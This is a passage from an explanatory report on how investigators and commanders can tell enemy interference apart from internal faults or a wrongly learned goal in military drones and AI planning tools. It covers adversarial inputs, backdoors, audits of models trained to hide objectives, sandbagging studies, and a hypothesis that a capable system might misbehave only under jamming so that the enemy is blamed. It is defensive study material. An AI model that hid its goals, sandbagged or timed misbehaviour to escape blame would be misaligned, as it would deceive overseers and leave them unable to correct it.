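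In 100 simulated missions with attacks on one to four types of sensor, DeLorean identified the right sensors 95 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 62.5 percent for three residual-based methods. The researchers also tested each method in 20 simulated missions with a 15-kilometre-an-hour wind and no attack. The residual-based methods each wrongly reported attacked sensors in three or four missions and DeLorean in one, though 20 missions is a small sample. On three real drones and a ground rover, DeLorean's average success rate was 92 to 98 percent.

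The wind result shows that an alarm doesn't prove enemy interference, since a breeze that most pilots would ignore set off the simpler methods. The DeLorean results have limits too. The tests imitated attacks by adding errors to the sensor readings in software, and a slowly growing GPS error could go unnoticed for 15 to 18 seconds. DeLorean also labels a sensor only "malicious" or "benign", never "broken", so a faulty GPS receiver whose readings jumped repeatedly would presumably count as malicious.

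Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of how machines withstand faults and attacks, writes that attacks are often precise and intermittent, which makes them hard to tell from natural disturbances with "purely statistical detectors". These detectors flag readings that are unusual compared with normal noise. An attacker who knows the limit can keep false readings just within it, while a sensor that nobody has tampered with may exceed it in bad weather. The survey is a single-author preprint, but this weakness follows from how the detectors work.

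### Replaying the flight

After the drone lands, investigators can feed its recorded sensor readings into the same version of the software on a test bench. If the software commands the same detour, the readings and the software were enough to produce it. That makes a mechanical fault such as a stuck rudder unlikely, but spoofing, a painted roof, a mistyped coordinate or a wrong goal could still explain the detour. If the software behaves normally on the bench, the investigators should suspect failed hardware, tampering during the flight or an incomplete log.

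A faithful replay needs the right timing as well as the right values. Dash and colleagues mention gyroscopes that take 400 readings a second and barometers that take 100, and software may behave differently if the readings arrive in a different order. Bulusu lists poor records of what happened inside machines as one of the field's four main gaps. He describes MAYDAY, a system that matches a crashed drone's path with its software logs to separate pilot error from bad weather and control bugs.

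Logs can also be false. As Bulusu recounts, the Stuxnet malware recorded 21 seconds of normal readings from Iranian centrifuges, then played them back to the operators while it drove the machines to destructive speeds. A replay of the operators' records would have shown nothing wrong.

#### Correcting the inputs

Investigators learn more by changing the inputs one at a time. They can replace the satellite fixes with positions from the radar, or edit the paint on the barn roof out of the image. If the detour disappears, the false input was necessary for it. If the detour remains after they correct every suspect input, the cause is probably inside the system.

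Investigators who test an edited image should also try a plain panel the size of the painted area, much as Shrestha and colleagues used a plain decal. Otherwise they may blame the pattern when any large patch would have had the same effect.

A recording also covers only the path the drone flew. If the software turns right where the drone turned left, the remaining images no longer match its path. The investigators then need a simulator, and the simulated scene may lack whatever set off the behaviour.

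Investigators need more replays when two causes act together. The emitter-hunting drone went astray only under jamming, so an investigator who just restored its satellite fix would see the detour disappear, blame jamming and send the drone back to work without finding the second cause. Testing two suspected causes properly takes four runs: with both present, with each alone and with neither.

If the detour continues in a replay with genuine inputs, the replay still does not identify the internal cause. It could be a coding error, a bad flight plan, a wrong goal or a backdoor whose trigger nobody recognised and removed.

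### Giving the images to a second model

If the investigators suspect target recognition, they can run the recorded images through a different model. If the drone's model detected vehicles on the barn roof and the second model detects only a barn, the drone's model probably made a mistake, whether or not an enemy caused it. If both models detect vehicles, there may be real vehicles or a good decoy there.

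Two models may both be wrong about a painted pattern, because adversarial inputs often carry over from one model to another. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the scene. Models trained on similar data can also make the same mistake without enemy interference. The best second model is trained by other people on other images, or uses a different sensor. A model that uses a heat camera, for example, should not mistake paint for warm engines.

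Cross-checks between sensors also have limits. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) arranged tests between the parts of a self-driving car's vision system into a graph and searched for the smallest set of faults that would explain the results. They also worked out how many simultaneous faults such a graph can identify with certainty, which depends on how much the parts overlap. If a camera and a laser scanner disagree and there is nothing else to check them against, nobody can tell which is wrong. Looking for the smallest set of faults makes sense when parts fail by chance, but an enemy may deceive two sensors at once.

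This check tests only recognition. At the lorry park, both models would correctly identify the lorries, and the fault would be in how the drone responded.

#### Why not build a detector for adversarial inputs?

A program that flags adversarial inputs directly would be simpler, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten such detectors and found that many missed adversarial images even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use.

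Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difficulty is not just a matter of poor design. Suppose a model can refuse to label an image, and that an attacker who changes an image by up to a distance ε can never make it give a wrong label. It either answers correctly or refuses. Tramèr showed how to turn this detector into a model that always gives the right label for changes up to ε/2:

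1. Give the altered image to the detector, and use its label if it offers one.
2. If it refuses, search every image within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that it accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds because the original image is within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. The label is always right because any image within ε/2 of the altered one is within ε of the original, and the detector never mislabels images that close to the original.

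The search would take far too long to run in practice, but the result can be used to test claims about detectors. A detector that handles 90 percent of images with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 implies a model that correctly labels 90 percent with changes of up to 4 steps. The best comparable model in 2021 correctly labelled about 79 percent. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied models far better than any that existed, which suggests that their tests had been too easy.

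The theorem is about an attacker who finds the worst possible change, and a real enemy using paint may do much less. But investigators should not treat the lack of an alert from a detector as proof that nobody tampered with the scene. A photograph of the roof taken by someone at the site would be better evidence, if the site is safe to reach.

Investigators may be able to learn how an attacker made an adversarial image. Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, trained a model to recognise which of three methods had produced an altered photograph. On small colour photographs it was right 50 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Identifying the method might help link two incidents, but the model starts from images already known to be adversarial.

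### Flying the same software somewhere quiet

The last field check is to fly identical drones far from the front. If spoofing or a painted roof caused the detour, they should behave normally. A mistyped coordinate will affect them only if someone loads the same flight plan. A drone with a wrong goal should repeat the behaviour, but only under the conditions that bring it out. It would pass on a test range with no vehicles outside the search area, and a drone with a backdoor would pass if the trigger was missing.

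Reproducing a rare failure takes many flights. If the detour happens on one flight in 40, the chance of not seeing it in 20 flights is (39/40)²⁰, or about 60 percent. The testers would need 119 flights for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. It may be quicker to search old logs for other drones that ran the same software and left their areas.

The table gives the predictions for four versions of the reconnaissance drone's detour.

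| Check | Spoofed position | Painted roof | Mistyped coordinate | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal strength and direction, in flight | Extra power, with the signals from one direction | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Satellite fix against radar and camera, in flight | Nine kilometres apart | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Map of transmitters, within minutes or hours | A transmitter in range | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
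| Replay of recorded inputs, after landing | Detour repeats | Detour repeats | Detour repeats | Detour repeats |
| Replay with true positions and a plain roof | Detour disappears | Detour disappears | Detour repeats | Detour repeats |
| Second recognition model | Labels are correct | May be fooled too | Labels are correct | Labels are correct |
| Same software in a quiet area | Flies normally | Flies normally | Repeats only with the same flight plan | Repeats only if there are vehicles outside the search area |

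The mistyped coordinate and the wrong goal differ only in the last row. In this case, an investigator can tell them apart by reading the flight plan, but a coding error deep in the software would be much harder to distinguish from a wrong goal.

### Audits for hidden objectives

AI researchers have begun to test whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective. Most of this work uses language models, so it applies more directly to planning tools than to drones. The usual design is an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another team or program tries to discover it.

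In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58 percent with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings of text for the suspect model to continue.

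The researchers also gave the agent interpretability tools, which examine or alter the numbers inside a model as it works. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easier to audit, but made little difference on many of the others. One tool, which tried to push the model towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3 percent.

The agent knew that every model was hiding something, so the experiment does not show how often it would wrongly flag an innocent one. After an anomaly, investigators need to know whether there is a hidden objective at all. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include innocent models. The auditors received five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during a test, and three had harmless quirks designed to look suspicious. After 160 person-hours, the auditors classified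 only one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three innocent models. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

These models were harder to audit than usual because the other team had built them to fool auditors. One team's results on five models also give no reliable error rate. Even so, the false accusations are a reason not to blame misalignment just because a model looks odd under close examination.

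A newer method has done better on selected cases. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that clearly showed their hidden behaviour when prompted, so the result is little evidence of how well the method finds faint or rare behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also points out a problem with the whole approach: results depend on how researchers planted the behaviour, and it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviour that arises naturally in training.

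These methods suit a laboratory better than a front line. Auditors need the model itself, time for thousands of queries and similar models for comparison. Some methods also require retraining the model. A crew with an intermittent link can't meet any of these requirements. The unit could send a copy of the software to the rear, but an answer that takes weeks won't help it decide whether to fly the next day.

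A drone's search software can't answer questions, so auditors would have to test it by changing the drone's surroundings. Langosco and colleagues did this when they moved the coin and watched where the agent went. Testers could do the same in simulation by placing vehicles inside and outside the search area, since the drone's detour would have given them a good idea of what to vary.

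## How should a commander weigh the explanations and decide what to do?

Replays and audits can take weeks, but a commander has to decide whether the same drones fly tomorrow. The commander usually has a radar track, a report of jamming and perhaps a log, and cannot be certain what caused the detour. Probability theory shows how far each fact should change the commander's opinion, and how strong a suspicion must be to justify grounding a fleet.

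### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule tells us how to revise a probability after new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. Odds of 0.25 become 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent.

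Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, writes the same rule with logarithms, so that the evidence is added instead of multiplied. Each piece of evidence then shifts the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the starting odds. His subject is a program for diagnosing root damage in apple trees. The problem is similar to the drone's because several causes can produce the same symptom, more than one may be present, and the grower has to choose a treatment before knowing the cause.

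### One detour, with invented numbers

Suppose a unit flies many sorties (single flights) with drones like the reconnaissance drone. The numbers below are invented, because the accounts of drone losses in Ukraine give no breakdown by cause, and nobody knows how often military software has a wrong goal.

- Enemy interference is present on 60 percent of sorties.
- There is a 1 percent chance that the software has a wrong goal.
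- Interference, when present, is enough to cause a detour half the time. So is a wrong goal.
- Everything else together causes a detour on 2 percent of sorties.
- The causes work independently, so the presence of one makes another neither stronger nor weaker.

A detour fails to happen only if every possible cause fails to produce it. Multiplying those chances together gives the chance of an uneventful flight, and the rest is the chance of a detour:

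| Interference | Wrong goal | Chance of no detour | Chance of a detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Absent | Yes | 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Present | No | 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Present | Yes | 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.245 | 0.755 |

Suppose a drone makes a detour and the crew rule out interference. A detour is then 0.51/0.02 = 25.5 times as probable if the software has the wrong goal as it is if the software doesn't. The odds of a wrong goal rise from 1/99 to 25.5/99, or 0.258, which is a probability of about 20 percent.

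If the crew find there was interference, the likelihood ratio is only 0.755/0.51 = 1.48, because interference would often have caused a detour anyway. The odds of a wrong goal rise from 1/99 to 1.48/99, or 0.015, which is a probability of about 1.5 percent.

The same detour is therefore much stronger evidence of a wrong goal when no one was jamming. Discounting it when someone was jamming is called explaining away, and it is correct reasoning. With these numbers, interference was present on about 97 percent of the sorties that ended in a detour, so a crew that assumes interference without checking will nearly always be right that it was there. But the detour still raises the probability of a wrong goal by about half, from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. A crew that dismisses the incident as "just jamming" loses that small amount of evidence.

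The method of combining causes, known as a "noisy OR", is only an approximation. Henrion compared it with probabilities that a plant pathologist had estimated one by one for an apple-tree symptom with three possible causes. The largest difference was 0.15, which is reassuring for that case, but the sources discussed here include no such comparison for drones.

#### When the discount should be reversed

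Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, asked people to think aloud about a man called Harry who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold, or he may be allergic to a cat. He notices small paw prints on the furniture, which make a cat more likely and a cold less likely. Then he hears a small dog barking in the next room, which accounts for the paw prints, so a cat becomes less likely and a cold more likely again. Given the paper's probabilities, the chance of a cold is about 52 percent after the sneezing, 27 percent after the paw prints and 45 percent after the barking.

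A commander should expect similar reversals. Suppose the crew blames a detour on jamming because an alarm went off, and a week later a technician discovers that the alarm was broken and nobody was jamming. The commander should then raise the probability of a wrong goal from 1.5 percent to 20 percent. That revision will happen only if someone reopens the incident, so the report should record why the crew blamed jamming.

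Finding interference can even increase suspicion of the software. Druzdzel (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, notes that although explaining away seems to be the most common pattern, observing one cause can sometimes make another more likely. This happens when one cause needs the other to have its effect. The emitter-hunting drone is an example, because it followed the strongest signal only after losing its satellite fix. Suppose that jamming alone causes a detour on 5 percent of jammed sorties, and that a wrong goal has no effect without jamming but is enough to cause a detour half the time with it. After a detour without jamming, the probability of a wrong goal is still 1 percent. After a detour with jamming, it is about 7 percent, so a commander who automatically suspected the software less after finding a jammer would be making a mistake.

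### How a correct discount leads to delay

On the original assumptions, 1.5 percent is a reasonable figure after one detour under jamming. Later detours could change it, depending on what the unit learns from them.

Suppose 80 percent of detours under jamming end over a group of vehicles if the software has the wrong goal, and 20 percent do if it doesn't. Each detour that ends over vehicles then favours the wrong-goal explanation by 4 to 1, and each one that ends over an empty field counts against it just as strongly. If crews don't record what was below the drone, they may have only weaker clues, such as whether it flew steadily or wandered. If 60 percent of detours are steady with a wrong goal and 50 percent are steady without one, a steady detour favours the wrong-goal explanation by only 1.2 to 1.

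This is how the probability changes if each later incident brings evidence of the same strength, all pointing the same way:

| Further incidents | Evidence of 4 to 1 each | Evidence of 1.2 to 1 each | Nothing that separates the causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 19% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 49% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 79% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 8.5% | 1.5% |
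| 24 | Over 99.9% | 54% | 1.5% |

A wrong goal becomes more likely than not after four incidents with good evidence, or after 24 with weak evidence. If the crews record only that they were jammed and that the drone left its area, which fits both explanations equally well, the probability of a wrong goal is still 1.5 percent after 100 reports.

This example assumes that everyone weighs the evidence carefully and without bias, which real crews may or may not do. Even so, the commander in the right-hand column is stuck, because the reports contain nothing to reason from. Much of the delay can therefore come from what people write down after an incident, which an army can change fairly easily. Adding the question "What was underneath the drone when it stopped?" to the report form could shorten the delay by 20 incidents.

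A very capable system might wait for jamming before misbehaving so that people would blame the enemy, but this is only a hypothesis.

### Why incidents should be pooled

The table's figures hold only if somebody carries the result of each incident forward to the next. Suppose four crews in four different units each see one detour, with evidence favouring misalignment by 4 to 1. Each crew starts from the same 1.5 percent probability of misalignment, reaches 5.6 percent and reports probable jamming. Each report is reasonable on its own, but the four incidents together would justify a probability of 79 percent.

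Combining evidence from different flights makes sense because, if the software has a wrong goal, every drone running it has that goal until someone changes the software. Interference varies with the place and the hour, so knowing whether somebody jammed Monday's flight is little help in explaining Thursday's flight 100 kilometres away. Monday's evidence about the software still applies fully on Thursday, provided nobody has changed the software in between.

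The same contrast suggests how to sort the pool. Detours that continue after a unit's drones move to another sector are probably caused by the software, while detours that stop when the drones leave a valley are probably caused by something in the valley.

Flights without interference deserve particular attention. In the example, a detour in quiet conditions has a likelihood ratio of 25.5, compared with 1.48 under jamming, so it takes about eight jammed detours to provide as much evidence as one quiet detour. Where jamming is constant, the unit almost never gets a quiet flight by chance and may have to arrange one.

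The pool should also include flights on which nothing happened. On the assumptions above, 51 percent of jammed sorties end in a detour if the software is sound and 75.5 percent if it has the wrong goal. If 30 out of 40 jammed sorties ended in detours, that count alone would raise the probability of a wrong goal from 1 percent to about 56 percent. If 20 out of 40 did, the probability would fall almost to zero. A unit that reports only detours cannot do this calculation. The result also depends heavily on the 51 percent figure. A stronger enemy jammer could raise the true rate to 75 percent with no fault in the software, so the details of each incident are probably safer evidence than the detour rate.

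#### Software that keeps changing

Reports can be pooled only if the drones were running software with the same learned part. Pooling may become difficult for planning tools. In a strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, orders its digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. If a supplier released a new model every four months and a planning tool produced one strange answer a month, each version would collect about four incidents before the next replaced it.

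Evidence about an earlier version still counts when a new one arrives, because developers often train successive models on similar data. Suppose the pooled probability of a flaw has reached 79 percent and there is a 50 percent chance that the flaw survives the update. The new version should then start at about 40 percent rather than back at 1 percent. Frequent updates also help to identify the cause. If the strange answers stop on the day of an update while the jamming continues, that is good evidence that the fault was in the old version. This comparison requires the version number on every report.

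### Dependent incidents and unknown base rates

A commander can multiply the evidence from four incidents together only if each incident is a separate piece of evidence. If all four detours ended over the same lorry park in the same week, a single new spoofer whose false signals happened to push drones that way could explain them all. The four reports might then be little stronger evidence than one, and the probability of misalignment should be nearer 5.6 percent than 79 percent.

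Henrion describes the same problem in the orchard. His expert first thought that cold damage in one orchard and reports of cold damage across the region each depended only on the winter weather records. On reflection, the expert realised that the two were still connected even when the weather records were known, because the model left out whether the region had actually suffered cold damage, which nobody could observe directly. Henrion generally advises treating an unexpected connection as a sign of a hidden variable and adding that variable to the model. For drones, the hidden variable might be a transmitter, a batch of cameras, a maintenance team or a flight-plan template that several crews copied. Investigators can group incidents that share one of these and count each group as roughly one incident.

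Even with better statistics, pooling can't distinguish a wrongly learned goal from an ordinary coding error, because both belong to the shared software and both persist. Ten detours across five sectors are strong evidence that something inside the drones is wrong, but not necessarily that they learned the wrong goal. A commander deciding whether to ground the drones may not need to know which it is, but the engineers who have to repair them do.

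The other weak point is the 1 percent. It is a guess, and reasonable people might put it ten times higher or lower. The table shows how much this matters:

| Starting probability of a wrong goal | After a detour without interference | After a detour with interference | Further incidents to pass even odds, at 4 to 1 | At 1.2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.15% | 5 | 36 |
| 1% | 20% | 1.5% | 4 | 24 |
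| 10% | 74% | 14% | 2 | 10 |

After a single incident, the starting guess about the cause matters a great deal, and two officers who disagree about it will also disagree about the incident. Overcoming that difference takes only three incidents if each provides strong evidence, but 26 if each provides weak evidence. This follows from Henrion's use of logarithms, in which an error in the starting odds is a fixed amount that later evidence has to offset. So when nobody knows the base rate, as is normally the case with misalignment, better records help more than further argument about the starting odds.

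The exception is a starting probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio. A commander who regards a wrong goal as impossible can therefore never learn otherwise. Henrion points out that "almost certain" and "absolutely certain" can have drastically different results.

### From probability to a decision

A commander does not have to believe that the software has a wrong goal before grounding it. A small chance of a very large loss can be enough. If p is the probability of a wrong goal, L is the loss it would cause if the drones kept flying, and C is the cost of withdrawing them, the rule is:

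withdraw if p × L is greater than C

At 1.5 percent, the loss would have to be about 68 times the harm from withdrawal, compared with about five times at 20 percent and only 1.3 times at 79 percent.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the classic medical version, in which treatment is right above this probability:

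threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If "treatment" means withdrawing the drones, H equals C, because withdrawing sound drones does harm C and brings no benefit. B equals L − C, the loss avoided minus the harm of withdrawing. The formula then simplifies to C/L, which is the rule above.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against double counting, where an outcome is included in both the definition of a disease and the harm it does. A commander could make the same mistake by asking for the probability that the software will attack the wrong thing, then multiplying it by the full loss from such an attack. It is cleaner to let p be the chance that the software has a wrong goal and L the average loss if it does, including flights on which the goal would do no harm. L and C should also cover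 the same period and the same drones, such as the whole fleet for the week until test results arrive.

The answer depends heavily on the system. The unarmed reconnaissance drone might waste some flights and miss some enemy vehicles, but that harm is unlikely to reach 68 times the value of having the drone. An air-defence battery that might fire on friendly aircraft could easily exceed that ratio in a single incident, but switching it off during a missile attack could also lead to many deaths. A commander can't use these numbers to decide how many pilots are worth how many people on the ground, but using them makes it harder to leave that comparison unstated.

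When the base rate of misalignment is unknown, the commander can try both ends of the plausible range, such as 0.1 and 10 percent. With a starting guess of 10 percent, one jammed detour justifies withdrawing the system if the loss from keeping a misaligned one would be more than 7 times the loss from withdrawing it. With a guess of 0.1 percent, it would have to be more than 680 times. If the ratio is clearly below 7, the commander should keep the system whichever guess is right, and if it is clearly above 680, the commander should withdraw it.

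The Department of War memorandum, which is about how quickly to adopt AI, tells the armed forces to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In terms of the rule, this amounts to a claim that C is large compared with p × L, though the memorandum gives no figures. The claim may well be right for most systems on most days, when p is small. It would be a poor guide after four pooled incidents, because it could then hold only if a wrong goal would do hardly more damage than grounding the drones.

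#### Continue, restrict or withdraw

Commanders also have options between flying as usual and grounding everything. They can keep the drones out of certain sectors, shorten their flights, take away their weapons or require a person to confirm each target. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes a similar approach in medicine, with two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats without further tests above the upper one.

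Suppose withdrawal costs 100 units and a wrong goal would cause a loss of 1,000 if the drones flew as usual. Restricting them costs 20 units and prevents 70 percent of the loss. The expected costs, again with invented numbers, are:

| Situation | Probability of a wrong goal | Continue | Restrict | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detour, with interference | 1.5% | 15 | 24 | 100 |
| One detour, without interference | 20% | 205 | 81 | 100 |
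| Four further incidents at 4 to 1 | 79% | 793 | 258 | 100 |

By the table's figures, continuing is best below about 3 percent, restricting between 3 and 27 percent, and withdrawing above that. If restriction weren't available, the commander would have to ground the drones at 10 percent. So a good intermediate option lets the commander act earlier on a suspicion and wait longer before giving up the system. It also gives the commander time for tests, which the table leaves out.

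Restrictions can fail, however. Keeping Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 did not prevent the loss of the F/A-18. The Department of Defense directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area to end the attack or ask its operator for further input. This automatic restriction is sensible, but a spoofed drone may compute a position inside the area when it is well outside it, and an operator can't answer over a jammed link.

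The directive neither favours nor opposes withdrawal. It aims to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level, and states that this does not mean "never engaging targets". Some of its other requirements affect C by changing how long a withdrawn weapon is out of service. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, testers must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, which should shorten its absence. But if the repair changes the algorithms substantially, the new version may need senior approval again before development and before fielding, although officials can ask for a waiver in urgent cases. A commander who expects a three-day repair and gets a three-month review has underestimated C by a factor of 30.

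### Could an enemy exploit the rule?

If anomalies lead to withdrawal, an enemy can ground a fleet by causing anomalies. Suppose an army grounds all drones with the same software once they make four detours in a week. In the example, jamming causes a detour about half the time, so the enemy needs to jam only about eight sorties. Jamming that used to spoil individual flights could then take the whole fleet out of the war. This is a serious objection, especially to the simplest and most cautious rules.

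The directive does not discuss it. The Department of Defense's nearest requirement is that systems work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers could reasonably treat the withdrawal rule as part of the system and have a team playing the enemy try to trigger it.

One reply is to base the decision on the probability of an internal fault instead of the number of anomalies. If drones made four detours under heavy jamming and nothing in the records pointed to the software, that probability would barely change and the drones would keep flying. To get them grounded, the enemy would have to fake evidence of a wrong goal, for example by leaving old lorries where spoofed drones are likely to end up. This is harder than jamming, but an enemy who knew which evidence the commander relied on could try it.

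Allowing for such tricks makes the commander harder to fool but slower to notice a real fault. Suppose the commander thinks the enemy stages half of all detours so that they end over vehicles. Detours would then end over vehicles 90 percent of the time with a wrong goal and 60 percent without one, so each one that does would multiply the odds of a wrong goal by 1.5 instead of 4. It would take 11 further incidents, instead of four, for those odds to pass even. It helps to look for evidence that the enemy can't touch, such as tests on a copy of the software far from the front, although these are slow and can miss a fault.

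Partial restriction makes the trick less rewarding for the enemy. In the example above, the trick would do 20 units of harm instead of 100, and the drones would remain available in an emergency. But sometimes a restriction is what the enemy wants. If a few staged incidents make every air-defence battery wait for human confirmation, the batteries would respond more slowly to a mass attack the next morning.

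The army could also keep the threshold secret, which would probably help for a while. But crews and maintenance staff have to know when to stop flying, so many people would know the number. The enemy can also watch the sky, and if drones disappear after the fourth incident on two separate occasions, it will know the threshold. Secrecy also makes pooling harder, because allies who fly the same software may not learn why it was grounded.

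A threshold that varies at random is harder for the enemy to work out from observation. An enemy who wants the drones grounded on the morning of an offensive could not be sure whether three incidents or ten would be enough. But the average number of incidents needed could stay the same, so over a long war the enemy might ground the drones about as often as with a fixed threshold. On some days, the commander would also have to keep flying a system that should be withdrawn according to the calculation, purely to remain unpredictable. That may be acceptable for a reconnaissance drone, but it is much harder to defend for a weapon that might be attacking the wrong people.

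An automatic rule gives the fastest protection but is also the easiest to trigger on purpose. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles supporting document* proposed "human or automated disengagement" of systems that showed unintended behaviour. The department's current principles, adopted later, in 2020, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate such systems but omit the words "human or automated". One compromise would be to let software end a single drone's flight and leave decisions about the fleet to a person. Even that person may have little time. According to NDTV, the American targeting guidance of April 2026 warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In that case, commanders would need to agree on thresholds before the fighting, when they also have time to consider how an enemy might abuse them.

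The objection also overstates what the enemy gains. If jamming sends half of all sorties astray, grounding the drones gives up only the useful half, so C is smaller where the enemy can cause anomalies at will. The enemy can also exploit an army that never withdraws its drones. If he had planted a backdoor in the software, he could switch on a jammer whenever he used the backdoor, and an army that always blamed the jammer would keep flying the drones.

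## What did investigators find where enemy action was an early explanation?

The drone fleet calculations used invented numbers. Real investigators rarely have numbers to work with, only a first guess and whatever evidence survives. In eight cases between 1967 and 2024, a machine or its crew did something unexpected, and people disagreed, at least for a while, about whether somebody had attacked the machine.

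### The radars that went blind in 1967

On 23 May 1967, heavy interference hit the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, whose stations in Alaska, Greenland and Yorkshire watched for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The system gave about 15 minutes' warning of an attack. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016) explains that people took the interference for jamming, and that Cold War commanders regarded full-scale jamming of these sensors as a potential act of war.

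Crews prepared nuclear bombers for launch. At least a few crews went to their aircraft and some may have reached the runway, according to EARTH Magazine's *Space weather forecasters avert war*, but there are no detailed records for each base.

The interference came from the Sun. That afternoon (American time), a group of sunspots produced three flares and a series of radio bursts. A radar detects faint echoes of its own pulses, and solar noise on its frequency can drown them out just as a jammer would. Nobody was measuring the Sun at 440 megahertz, the radars' operating frequency, but an observatory in Massachusetts recorded the strongest burst yet seen at 606 megahertz. Knipp and colleagues consider it virtually certain that the burst was also extremely strong at 440. They also calculated that the Sun was above the horizon at all three stations and particularly well lined up with the Greenland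 radar.

A few Air Force solar forecasters worked this out at the time. Their unit had started in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and later moved into the Colorado headquarters of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the radars. Using reports from solar observatories, they persuaded senior officers that the Sun was a likely cause, and the bombers returned to their normal state of alert. Knipp and colleagues don't say exactly when this happened, but it seems to have been before any bomber took off. A launch would have been hard to reverse because the storm was also disrupting the radio links that commanders would have used to recall the aircraft.

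According to an older Air Force account, which they quote, the forecasters told NORAD about the flare in real time, but other agencies did not know about it and "made uninformed decisions". People at those agencies were therefore acting on the wrong explanation when the forecasters already had the right one.

Several observatories and satellites independently recorded the solar burst, so the evidence for it is very good. The evidence for what the commanders thought and did is weaker. It comes largely from the memories of people who were there, some of whom co-wrote the paper, and from tributes to the forecasters' commander after his death in 2015.

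Nature is a fourth possible cause whenever a radio-dependent system misbehaves. A solar burst is neither enemy interference nor an ordinary fault as defined here, since no part broke and nobody made a mistake. The problem happened again in July 2002, when a flare made a NORAD radar report several incoming objects that did not exist. By then the Air Force had a space weather centre, which had already warned of the flare.

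### Two boats off Farsi Island

On 12 January 2016, two small US Navy boats set out on a 259-nautical-mile trip from Kuwait to Bahrain. They strayed into Iranian waters around Farsi Island, in the middle of the Persian Gulf, and one of them had engine trouble. While they were stopped, Iranian forces seized both boats and their ten sailors, and released the sailors the next morning. Many people suspected that Iran had lured the boats there by spoofing their satellite navigation.

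Sixteen days later, USNI News (2016), the news service of the US Naval Institute, reported that the crews had misjudged their position through human error and that there was no evidence of spoofing. Its sources were anonymous, and not everyone believed them. In an April article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2016), Goward, a retired Coast Guard captain, tested the spoofing theory by looking for means, motive and opportunity. For means, Iran claimed to have spoofed an American drone in 2011, and a hacker had since sold spoofing kits for around 300 dollars. For motive, the seizure embarrassed the United States on the day of the president's State of the Union address. For opportunity, some Navy leaders had reportedly been discouraging radar use, which would leave crews more dependent on satellite navigation, and some sailors used the unencrypted civilian signal for routine trips.

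Each of these points makes spoofing more plausible in general, but none of them helps determine whether the boats were spoofed or just lost, because Iran would have had the same means and motive if the crews had taken a wrong turn. Goward conceded that nobody might ever know how much opportunity Iran had.

He also expected that policymakers might keep the investigation secret, but the Navy published it on 30 June, five and a half months after the seizure. In *Navy Releases Results of Riverine Command Boat, Farsi Island Investigation* (2016), the Navy blamed poor leadership and disregard for risk management and mission planning standards. The boats had left their planned route before the engine failed.

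According to the Portland Press Herald's account of the investigation report, the crews saw land, checked their navigation displays and found a small purple dot where the land was. They did not enlarge the dot, which would have brought up the label "Farsi Island", and they did not use the paper charts on board. A spoofer who had shifted the boats' computed position by several miles would also have shifted the dot relative to the land, or removed it from the screen. The displays agreed with what the sailors could see, which is much more probable if the receivers were working properly. The drone's crew could make the same comparison of satellite and visual position with a camera and a map.

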